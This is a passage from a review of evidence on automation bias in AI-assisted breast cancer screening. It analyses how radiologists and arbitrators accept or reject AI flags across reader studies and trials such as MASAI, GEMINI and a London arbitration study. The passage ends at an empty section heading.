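This alone could produce an effect as large as the study found. Suppose that second readers correct 60% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, regardless of who or what made them. If half of the AI's errors are obvious but only a tenth of the radiologists' are, readers will correct 40% of the AI's errors and 24% of the radiologists'. The odds of correction are then about 2.1 times as high for the AI, even though readers have the same attitude toward both.

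Randomly assigning the first reader does not remove this problem, because the AI and the radiologists make mistakes on different images. A comparison limited to wrong opinions therefore uses different images for the AI than for the radiologists. A stricter test would give second readers the same mark on the same image and randomise only whether they believe it came from an AI.

### Tests with too much cancer

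Reader studies usually contain far more cancer than a screening list does, because otherwise they would need thousands of images. The study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, which covered 379 women with cancer and 379 without, shows what this can do to the results. The table sets out its three readings, each after consensus discussion. The last two columns apply each pair of rates to 10,000 women with 60 cancers. (The paper's abstract gives 323 of 379 for the original specificity of 98%, a misprint for the 373 in its results.)

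| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Cancers recalled per 10,000 | Healthy women recalled per 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 37 | 157 |
| Enriched test, no AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | 49 | 3,252 |
| Enriched test, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 45 | 1,390 |

The study radiologists evidently became much readier to recall patients, although nobody had told them how much cancer the list contained. A lower decision criterion does not fully explain the results, because it would have left d′ roughly unchanged. The study radiologists also worked without earlier images or biopsy histories, which would have made healthy and cancerous breasts harder to tell apart. The original d′ is also imprecise because it rests on only six false alarms.

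Taken alone, the results of the two enriched sessions can be read in two ways. With AI, the radiologists found 23 fewer cancers, which looks like harmful deference. They also made 53 false alarms instead of 124, and their d′ rose, which looks like a clear benefit. The individual reads show a strong pull toward withdrawing flags. In the AI session, readers withdrew a flag 168 times, including 57 times for women with cancer, and added one only six times.

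Neither conclusion applies to ordinary screening. The original readers recalled only six of the healthy women, so there were hardly any false alarms for an AI to remove. They also missed 147 of the cancers, and an AI cannot cause readers to miss cancers they would have missed without it.

The effect on sensitivity might reverse with different readers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues concluded that the AI drew readers towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity. Alone, the AI flagged 69% of the cancers with a specificity of 96%. The study radiologists found fewer cancers when they moved towards those figures. The original readers had flagged 64% of cancers before consensus, also with a specificity of 96%, so the same shift would have led them to find slightly more.

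Researchers often re-weight enriched results to match a screening population. The review of screening workflows by Sossavi and colleagues, for example, excluded studies in which more than 10% of cases were cancers unless the results had been re-weighted. Re-weighting corrects the positive predictive value for prevalence, but it cannot correct for readers applying a different criterion than they would in a normal session. The last two columns of the table are re-weighted this way. They imply that, without AI, the study radiologists would recall a third of all women, whereas the original readers' rates imply about 2%. An enriched test can still compare two displays, or two groups of readers, on the same list, but its absolute rates of detection, recall and deference are unsuitable for forecasting those rates in a screening service.

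### When the answers depend on the AI

All of these measures depend on the researchers knowing the right answer. If the people who set the reference standard saw the AI's output, they may have deferred to it themselves. Suppose an AI flags 85 of 100 cancers, and an expert panel that can see its output accepts its negative verdict on five of the 15 it missed. The study will then count only 95 cancers, and the AI's apparent sensitivity will rise from 85% to 89%. A reader who followed the AI on those five women will score as correct, and one who recalled them will appear to have raised five false alarms.

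The reference standard can also favour the AI even when the people who set it haven't seen the AI's output. Baltay and colleagues trained their AI on labels from the public collection that supplied the test images. By those labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the old labels or the AI's predictions, and found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call. By the panel's labels for the other 27, the AI raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Switching to the new standard also halved the study's measure of over-reliance, agreement with wrong AI output, from 15.6% of reads to 7.8%, with no change in the readers' behaviour. A little over half of that fall came from leaving out the ambiguous images, and the rest from changing the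 labels. The panel's members often disagreed with one another, so its labels are not clearly better than the old ones.

Screening has a version of this problem even when biopsy supplies the diagnosis, because only recalled women have a biopsy. If a reader defers to the AI and misses a cancer, the woman will be recorded as healthy until she develops symptoms or attends another screen. A study that ends before then will count the deferential read as correct. Longer follow-up reduces the problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 39 months of follow-up in its retrospective part, and NHS first readers had a sensitivity of 44%. The Danish first readers had 64% over 24 months. Part of the gap probably reflects the longer period, which includes more cancers that were missed or had yet to grow. A study should therefore follow women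 for equally long with and without AI.

Reader studies are less prone to bias when their images predate the use of AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used mammograms from 2010 to 2013 and took the diagnoses from a regional cancer registry, so the AI under test could not have influenced who had a biopsy. In archives from services that already use AI, the cancers recorded soon after screening will include too many that the AI flagged and too few that it missed. A reader study that uses these archives will make deference to the AI look safer than it is.

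## When the AI advises and the reader decides

Software advised mammogram readers long before modern AI. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the R2 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system that marked suspicious spots and left the decision to the reader. According to its labelling, readers who used it as directed were no more likely to miss a cancer than readers without it. Later studies gave reasons to doubt this, and experiments with modern AI have raised the same doubt.

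### Older aids that only marked suspicious spots

In a British trial that Taylor and colleagues published in 2004, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker, which did not significantly change their sensitivity or specificity. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the system had missed, too few to show what readers do when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Of the 30 cases that were cancers, the system had marked 10 correctly, put marks in the wrong place on 11 and left nine unmarked.

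Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial judged the new cases with CAD, unaware that it would miss so many. Their sensitivity was only 52%. To find out whether the cancers were too hard to see, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without CAD. Their sensitivity was 68%. The table breaks the results down by what CAD had marked. Its last column gives the change in z, the conversion used for d′, which makes changes from different starting points comparable.

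| Images | Number | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD | Change in z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 10 | 90% | 81% | −0.40 |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 11 | 66% | 53% | −0.34 |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 46% | 21% | −0.71 |
| No cancer, marked | 12 | 13% | 8% | −0.28 |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 12% | 6% | −0.38 |

Readers using CAD recalled fewer women in every group, including those whose cancers the system had marked correctly. If they had only required more suspicion before recalling anyone, all five changes would be about equal. Four of them are about 0.35, but the change for unmarked cancers was larger. A change of 0.35 would have left readers recalling 33% of those cancers, but they recalled 21%. Roughly half of the fall in recall of unmarked cancers therefore looks like a general reluctance to recall, and the rest looks like omission errors.

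Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. When these are excluded, readers recalled 54% of the unmarked cancers without CAD and 33% with it, still a larger fall than the general reluctance would produce. The researchers could not assign readers at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with CAD may therefore have been stricter from the start, which could explain a similar change in every row but not the extra fall in recall of unmarked cancers.

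Some readers did not notice how badly the system was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the system had missed the same share of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

The original trial's averages also hid opposite effects on different readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) rated each of the trial's 60 cancers by the share of readers who missed it unaided, and each reader by unaided sensitivity plus specificity, minus one. With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers gained 1.6 percentage points of sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct recalls in 1,977 reads. The six most discriminating readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 difficult cancers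 (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct recalls in 89 reads. The system gave less help with the difficult cancers, which readers missed more often unaided. It had correctly marked only four of them, compared with 37 of the easier ones.

The harm to the best readers is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues set the group boundaries after seeing the results. They also chose the best six readers by their unaided scores, so some may have had a lucky unaided session and then returned to their usual level. The researchers thought this unlikely, because readers' ability ratings did not correlate significantly with their unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08). But the six had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers unaided, compared with 29% for everyone else, so luck could still have played some part.

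A study described by the medical news outlet Patient Care gives clearer evidence of omission errors, because it compared masses that CAD marked with masses it did not. For cancers diagnosed within a year, sensitivity on marked masses was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. On unmarked masses, sensitivity was 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it. A general reluctance to recall would have lowered sensitivity on marked masses too. But the seven-point drop on unmarked masses is much smaller than the 25-point drop in the study by Alberdi and colleagues.

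Studies of hundreds of thousands of women also failed to show the expected benefit from CAD in routine use, after American clinics had already adopted it at scale (Pesapane, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). A large study by Fenton and colleagues found that readers became worse at telling cancer from its absence when they used CAD. The area under the curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer receives a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen cancer-free examination, so changing only the threshold for calling an examination positive would not lower it.

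### Ten NHS readers with a modern AI

Modern AI is much more accurate than the ImageChecker was, but readers still have to cope with its mistakes. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied this at the University of Nottingham with a commercial system from Lunit, and published the full results in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. They first worked unaided, then judged the same cases six weeks later with the AI, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

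The researchers deliberately chose cases on which the AI was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 cancer-free examinations. On the cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it (p = 0.002). A typical reader found ten of these 14 cancers without AI and five or six with it.

More surprisingly, median specificity on the wrongly marked examinations rose from 21% to 39% (p = 0.004), so the readers recalled fewer of these healthy women after seeing the AI's false marks. AuntMinnie describes one woman whose mammogram had three AI marks. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they worked unaided, but only two did so with the AI. Median read time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

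The eye-tracking data showed small changes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). The average fixation also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds with AI. AuntMinnie reports that this happened on the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract says it happened on the wrongly marked examinations. The abstract is right, because *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the *Radiology* paper as interpreting the shorter fixations as a "quicker, more superficial review of FP [false positive] prompts".

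The mix-up matters because Pesapane argues that the eye-tracking data explain why readers missed the cancers, and bases this partly on their having spent less time on those cases. Without that difference, only the lower fixation rate supports this explanation. The rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second read. One more fixation might have landed on the cancer, but an average rate cannot show this. Data on whether each reader who missed a cancer had looked at it would be better evidence.

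According to Hall, the researchers saw changes in gaze only when the AI was wrong. The display alone doesn't easily explain this, because an unmarked image looks the same to the reader whether or not the AI has missed something. Readers who search less when they see no marks should also do so on healthy women's images. But the study had only six unmarked healthy cases, so the researchers could easily have missed such a change.

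### Omission errors or a general shift

Taib and colleagues interpret their results as consistent with automation bias, but a stricter threshold for recall in the second round could explain at least part of them more simply. Readers who needed more suspicion before recalling anyone would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, as these readers did. The unaided round always came first, so anything that made readers stricter over time would look like an effect of the AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, who also put the AI session second, found the same combination of lower sensitivity and higher specificity.

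This explanation covers both results, whereas omission bias explains the missed cancers but not why false marks would make readers less willing to recall patients. In other settings, false marks have had the opposite effect. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that they made readers of brain scans, mainly inexperienced ones, more suspicious.

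The Nottingham readers may instead have taken low scores as advice against recall. In AuntMinnie's example, the AI gave its three marks scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which could reassure a reader who had been worried about the same spots. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser credits the readers with good judgement about false marks. That may be right, but the figures would be the same if the readers had applied a stricter criterion for recall.

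The sizes of the two changes suggest that a general shift doesn't fully explain them. On the wrongly marked examinations, the false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%, a change in z of about −0.52. The same change would have lowered sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to 52%, but sensitivity actually fell to 39%. The difference is about two of 14 cancers for a typical reader. With ten readers and so few cases, this is too small to prove an omission effect, though it is in the same direction as the effect in the older studies.

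Sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would be a much better test. If omission bias is the cause, it should stay level or rise with AI while sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed falls, whereas a general shift should lower both. For example, if readers had recalled 90% of the correctly marked cancers unaided, a shift of 0.52 would lower that to about 78%. The abstract by Taib and colleagues reports accuracy only for cases the AI got wrong, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

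A new experiment could separate the explanations more directly by balancing the order of the sessions and adding a group that reads the cases twice without AI. The AI might still cause a general shift, for instance if readers felt that catching faint cancers was now its job, but they would then apply a stricter criterion to marked and unmarked images alike. The experiment would also need many more unmarked images from healthy women. If readers search less when the AI marks nothing, they should give fewer false alarms on those images and miss more unmarked cancers.

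### Better accuracy in the Radboud study

An earlier eye-tracking study, from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, had a more favourable result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with the AI, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025).

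The researchers measured accuracy with a curve that covers every possible decision criterion, so a general shift towards or away from recall could not have produced the gain. The radiologists became better at telling cancer from its absence. However, their average sensitivity and specificity did not clearly change, so the study did not establish that they made better recall decisions at the criterion they used.

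HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* (2025) reports that, with AI support, radiologists spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancers, up from 4.4, while their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1%. Reading took about 30 seconds either way. The radiologists did not clearly reach the cancers any sooner, with average times of 3.4 and 3.8 seconds (p = 0.13), according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The AI may therefore have helped more by leading them to take a suspicious spot seriously than by helping them find it.

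The two eye-tracking studies are compatible because Gommers and colleagues measured the average effect of an AI that was usually right, while Taib and colleagues concentrated on AI mistakes. The same narrowing of attention could save readers time when the AI's marks are correct and make them miss a cancer when the marks are wrong. Gommers and colleagues acknowledged that relying too much on wrong suggestions could cause both missed cancers and unnecessary recalls.

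A service would need to know which effect is larger. Suppose an AI flags 85 of every 100 cancers, and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the other 15, as the Nottingham readers did. They would miss about five more cancers, and would have to gain nearly six points on the 85 flagged cancers to make up for it. The MASAI trial shows that a screening programme can gain sensitivity overall, although its result reflects the whole reading procedure as well as the AI's marks.

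### How wrong advice affects the decision

Marks on an image attract attention, which helps only if they are in the right place. In experiments by Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), people who searched mammograms for masses missed fewer when the software marked them correctly, but wrong marks increased both misses and false alarms. *The message matters* summarises this and related work as showing an "over-reliance effect", in which people miss more cancers outside the marked area than they would with no aid. The professional readers in the 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues did not clearly show this effect. Misplaced marks lowered their recall of cancers by no more than the general reluctance would have.

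Marks may also widen the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small pilot study with three readers of chest X-rays, boxes around suspicious areas helped the readers find lesions sooner. But they also took longer and looked at more of the lungs than without the boxes. Individual habits may matter as much as the display. Mehrizi, a speaker quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing*, says some radiologists look at the AI's suggestions while others look beyond or even against them.

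A reader may also stop searching too early. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that some of their readers did not finish searching images without marks because they had learned from the earlier trial that the system was very sensitive. This problem could be worse in ordinary screening than in laboratory tests. The Harvard vision researcher Dr. Wolfe says in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening than it was in both eye-tracking studies, where at least half of the women had it.

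Other readers may see the cancer and then dismiss it. Alberdi and colleagues had reason to think that some readers noticed an abnormality but took the lack of a mark as confirmation that it was harmless. The ImageChecker's designers built it to point out places to examine and did not intend a missing mark as a judgment on anything the reader had found. Modern systems encourage readers more openly to treat the output as a judgment because they give scores. Gommers thought low scores probably reassured the Radboud radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases.

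Reassurance of this kind is partly rational. Take an AI that marks 85% of cancers and 5% of healthy women's images. An unmarked image is then about six times as likely if the woman is healthy as if she has cancer (95% against 15%), so the reader should require more suspicion before recalling her. In the two-curve model behind d′, the best criterion rises by the natural logarithm of that ratio divided by the reader's d′. For the Danish first readers, whose d′ was 2.36, this gives:

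ln(0.95 / 0.15) / 2.36 = 0.78

That would lower their sensitivity on unmarked cancers from 64% to 33%. On marked images, the criterion should fall by 1.20 (ln(0.85 / 0.05) / 2.36), which would raise sensitivity to 94%. Overall, the readers would find 85% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, compared with 64% and 2.2% on their own.

Real gains would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that a cancer's difficulty for the AI is unrelated to its difficulty for the reader, and Povyakalo and colleagues found otherwise. Still, using a good AI well could produce a fall of about 30 points on unmarked cancers, as large as the one in Nottingham. Such a fall does harm when readers stop searching properly, which lowers their d′, or when the AI misses more cancers than they expect. The Nottingham cases were an extreme example of the second problem. Cancer was present in 26 of the 40 examinations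 that the AI had marked, correctly or falsely, and in 14 of the remaining 20. The AI's output was therefore almost useless as a guide to who had cancer, and readers who gave it the weight it would deserve in ordinary screening were likely to do worse.

To judge how reassuring an unmarked image is, readers mainly need to know how many cancers the AI misses. The false-alarm rate matters much less. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that radiologists took a system's false-alarm rate into account when it called a mammogram positive but not when it called one negative, which is close to correct. But readers in a screening service rarely hear about the cancers the AI misses, so its miss rate is harder for them to learn than its false-alarm rate.

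Checking a mark also takes less effort than checking an unmarked image. The reader can go straight to the marked spot and decide whether it looks like cancer. But to confirm that the AI has missed nothing, the reader has to search both breasts in full, which is the work the AI seemed to have saved. This difference could explain why the experienced readers in Nottingham dismissed many false marks but overlooked cancers the AI had not marked.

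The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people check AI advice less. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in 7% of cases. This did not happen more often under time pressure, but the experts' estimates moved closer to the AI's, and their performance suffered more when they relied on its advice. The experts were estimating a quantity rather than searching for a hidden target, so the result applies more directly to a reader judging a visible abnormality than to one who stops searching too soon.

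## When the AI counts as a reader or decides alone

When an AI only advises, the main danger is that readers will accept its mistakes. When its result counts as a read, someone has to decide what to do when that result differs from a human reader's, and that person can also do harm by rejecting the AI's correct flags.

### Second readers with the final say

In a double-reading experiment in Strasbourg, Sossavi and colleagues let the second reader make the final decision. Four radiologists served as second readers, and each judged mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes that a first reader had drawn around suspicious areas, and could accept, dismiss or add boxes. The experiment randomized whether the first reader was a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists and, separately, whether the second reader knew which. The boxes looked the same whether the AI or a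 radiologist had drawn them. The table shows what the second readers did with each kind of first opinion, counting each breast as one reading.

| First opinion | Readings | Second reader kept it | Second reader reversed it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancer, flagged | 316 | 303 | 13 |
| Cancer, missed | 52 | 32 | 20 |
| No cancer, flagged | 394 | 201 | 193 |
| No cancer, not flagged | 998 | 943 | 55 |

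The reversals corrected 213 readings and made 68 correct ones wrong. Second readers removed 49% of the false alarms but found only 38% of the missed cancers, perhaps because a false alarm has a box showing the reader where to check and a missed cancer does not.

They also dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI. The final decisions caught 85.2% of cancers when the AI read first and 90.7% when a human did. Each group had about 184 readings of breasts with cancer, so the gap is about ten readings, which the 13 dismissals could fully explain. Final accuracy was also lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%. The paper attributes this to the AI's false alarms, which do account for most of the difference because healthy breasts greatly outnumbered those with cancer, but the missed cancers are more serious for a screening service.

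The same readers were good at catching the AI's mistakes. With the correctness of the first opinion held equal, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI read as after a human one. Second readers also made more corrections when they knew whether a human or an AI had read first (19.1% against 13.6%). These percentages appear to be shares of readings rather than of errors, since second readers corrected 48% of all first-read errors and the percentages match 84 and 60 corrections in 440 readings each. Knowing the source made little difference to the number of dismissed cancers, which was seven with disclosure and six without.

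Second readers may have corrected the AI more often because some of its false alarms were easy to reject. Of its 304 false boxes, 56 surrounded large benign calcifications or normal tissue. The researchers did not sort the radiologists' false alarms this way, so it is unclear whether those were harder to spot. The researchers also gave the second readers a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures, which may have taught them what to look for.

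At least one of the researchers works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI, so the favourable finding on readers' behaviour should be treated with caution, although the paper also reports that the AI lowered final accuracy. The AI was a weak reader in this test. When the researchers set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, its specificity was only 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. These figures give a d′ of about 1.5 for the AI and 2.0 for the radiologists. A better AI might well have raised final accuracy, but readers could still have dismissed some of its correct flags.

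### Flags that arbitrators reject

English screening usually sends disagreements to arbitration instead of leaving them to the second reader. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested what arbitrators do when one opinion comes from an AI. They selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres and excluded about 4,400, nearly all because the AI could not read their images. For the rest, they paired the original first reader's opinion with either the original second reader's or a Google AI's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases afresh. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every recall.

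The AI pairing was non-inferior to two human readers, meaning the researchers could rule out its being worse by more than the set margin of five percentage points. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it. Both sensitivities are low because the 39-month follow-up included cancers that doctors found later, between screens or at the next one. The table shows how many cancers each pairing flagged before arbitration and how many remained flagged afterwards.

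| When doctors originally found the cancer | Cancers | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At this screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the pairing with the AI had flagged 124 of the 371 later cancers that the service had originally missed, and two humans had flagged 51. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21, so the AI pairing's lead fell from 73 cancers to 10.

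The arbitrators may have had little evidence to judge by, even though their overruling looks excessive. The AI alone flagged about 105 of the later cancers, and they rejected 80 of those flags (76%). They also rejected 74% of its flags on women without cancer (2,307 of 3,124), so they could hardly tell an early cancer from a false alarm. Distrust of the AI would have led them to reject more flags of both kinds, but if they could see the cancers, they should still have kept a larger share of the true flags.

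The AI's boxes were often unhelpful. Arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls, including 13 for cancers that had been found at the original screen. Experts had recorded the cancer's position in 84 of these cases. In 36, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who saw no cancer in the box was right about that spot. In 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else, which makes the dismissal harder to excuse. In the remaining 24, the AI had marked the cancer along with wrong places, or had marked one cancer and missed another.

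Arbitrators also dismiss cancers when no AI is involved. Among the cancers that the service had originally found, the new arbitrators dismissed 26 after two human reads and 24 after one human read and one AI read. Counting only overruled AI flags would have made such losses look like an effect of using AI, even though they also occurred without it.

The AI halved the number of ordinary reads but increased arbitration. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a read, the researchers estimated a saving in reading time of 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. These estimates account for the extra work of having two people read the images that the AI could not.

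### What earlier simulations assumed

Before this study, researchers usually estimated the effect of an AI reader by reusing old arbitration decisions. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, did so for 275,900 examinations from Britain and Hungary. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, they applied the original arbitrator's decision. If the case had never gone to arbitration, they applied the original second reader's opinion, which matched the first reader's.

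If both original readers cleared a woman and the AI flagged her, the simulation always uses the readers' decision, whatever the image shows. It therefore leaves out both the missed cancers that readers might have caught with the AI's opinion and the healthy women they might have recalled by deferring to it.

In the simulation, double reading with the AI caught only 27 (24%) of the 111 interval cancers that the AI had flagged. In the London study, real arbitrators upheld almost the same share of the AI's flags on later cancers. The agreement is partly luck, because the simulation's rule largely fixed its result in advance. The two methods differ more clearly on healthy women. The London arbitrators upheld 817 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, and the simulation would presumably have dismissed many of those 817 automatically.

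The simulation correctly predicted that arbitration would rise. It projected an increase from 3.3% to 12.3% of examinations, with 30% to 45% less work for readers overall. The software dates from 2023 or earlier, so its accuracy figures are out of date, but the problem with reusing old decisions applies to any AI.

### An extra review after double reading

A service can also keep the AI's output out of ordinary reading. In GEMINI, the Scottish evaluation by de Vries and colleagues, readers saw it only after double reading had ended without a recall, so they could not take reassurance from an unmarked image during the first reads. Ordinary reading found 106 cancers among 10,889 women, and the extra review found 11 more. Four of those 11 women had been through ordinary arbitration, so in their cases the AI's flag led senior readers to reverse a colleague's decision.

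The reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 848 of the 1,345 flagged cases and recalled 0.8% of those women, compared with 17% of the 114 whose cases took one to two minutes. Longer reviews may have revealed more, but suspicious images also take longer to judge, so the quick dismissals were not necessarily careless. Three of the 11 cancers were in cases reviewed for 30 seconds or less.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 flagged women whom the reviewers did not recall had cancer, because the three-year follow-up was not complete when the results appeared. Going by the London study, some of these women probably had cancer. The researchers had told reviewers to recall women even for subtle changes, which should have limited the number of missed cancers.

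The extra review increased recalls by 11.3% and the number of human reads by 6%. A stricter AI threshold would have cut the flagged cases from 1,345 to 896 and still found ten of the 11 cancers. The remaining risk is that routine readers will become less careful if they know an AI will check their work. There was no sign of this in GEMINI, where routine readers found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 8.0 in an earlier study at the same site. But de Vries and colleagues suggest that taking part in a study may have made readers more careful, and screening delays during the pandemic could also have raised the rate.

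### The same AI as adviser and as second reader

Most studies test only one role for the AI, which makes it hard to separate the role's effect from the software's. *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, a 2025 Italian study by Brancato, Magni and colleagues, compared several roles on the same 150 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. Twenty-six radiologists read them unaided and then, at least 15 days later, with the AI's marks and scores on screen. The researchers simulated double reading by combining unaided readings with each other or with the AI's, and counted a recall if either reading was positive. The d′ values in the table are approximate because they come from the average rates.

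| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One radiologist, unaided | 69.2% | 90.8% | 1.8 |
| AI alone | 83.3% | 89.3% | 2.2 |
| One radiologist with AI advice | 84.5% | 91.8% | 2.4 |
| Two radiologists, either can recall | 87.4% | 84.0% | 2.1 |
| One radiologist and AI, either can recall | 91.8% | 83.0% | 2.3 |

Giving the AI a binding vote instead of using it as an adviser raised sensitivity by 7.3 percentage points, but the false-alarm rate doubled from 8.2% to 17.0%. The two arrangements have nearly equal d′ values, so most of the difference lies in how much suspicion each requires for a recall.

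The comparison also shows that, with advice, the radiologists missed some cancers that either they or the AI could find alone. The AI missed five of the 30 cancers. For the pair to find 91.8% of the cancers, unaided radiologists must have found about half of those five on average. With advice, they found only 84.5% of the cancers. They must have dismissed some correct flags, or missed some unflagged cancers that they had found without help. The averages don't show which, and five missed cancers are too few to settle it.

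The advice session always came second, so practice or a general change in strictness could also have affected the results. A real service also would not usually let either reader recall a woman without arbitration. In the London study, Warren and colleagues found that arbitration lowered the AI pairing's sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2% and raised its specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. The 91.8% in the Italian simulation is therefore a poor forecast of what an independent AI reader would achieve in England.

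### Triage in MASAI and the limits of a workflow trial

The strongest evidence for giving an AI some authority comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised women in a working service to AI triage or standard double reading and followed them for interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reports the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard double reading. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant. According to de Vries and colleagues, an earlier analysis found 44% less reading work with AI.

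Roughly two thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might not have caused symptoms for years. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening out of those found either at screening or before the next round (interval cancers). Together with the detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, the two sensitivities imply about 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.78 without. If interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

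MASAI can't isolate the effect of automation bias because it changed several things at once. Most examinations lost their second reader, radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks, and a rule favoured recall for the highest-risk women. If any of these changes improved results, the improvement could hide harm from radiologists deferring to the AI.

The trial's overall sensitivity could hide differences in how radiologists respond to the AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI flags 85% of cancers. Radiologists who recall 90% of the flagged cancers and 27% of the unflagged ones will reach a sensitivity of about 80.5%. So will radiologists who recall 85% of the flagged cancers and 55% of the unflagged ones. But for every 100 cancers, the first group misses about four more of the unflagged ones, possibly because the lack of a flag reassured them. To detect the difference, researchers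 could keep the triage rule and randomly hide the score and marks from some of the radiologists.

GEMINI simulated a different kind of triage, in which the AI replaced the second reader only when its result matched the first reader's decision not to recall a woman. At one threshold, this cut human reads by 37% and recalls by 12.2% without losing any of the 106 cancers found in routine screening. With so few cancers, the true loss could still be nearly 3%. Combining this rule with the live extra review would have cut reads by 31% if one person did each extra review, or 19% if three did.

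The UK has begun a much larger trial, called EDITH, to test whether an AI can replace one of the two human readers. Recruitment started in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (The New Statesman, Ghana, 2026). *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (The Cancer Letter, 2026) reports that the organisers plan to invite nearly 700,000 women. At least one radiologist will still read every image, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, Xinhua, 2026). EDITH has no results yet. It should provide evidence about AI as a reader in live NHS screening, but not about leaving images unread by radiologists.

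### Images that no radiologist reads

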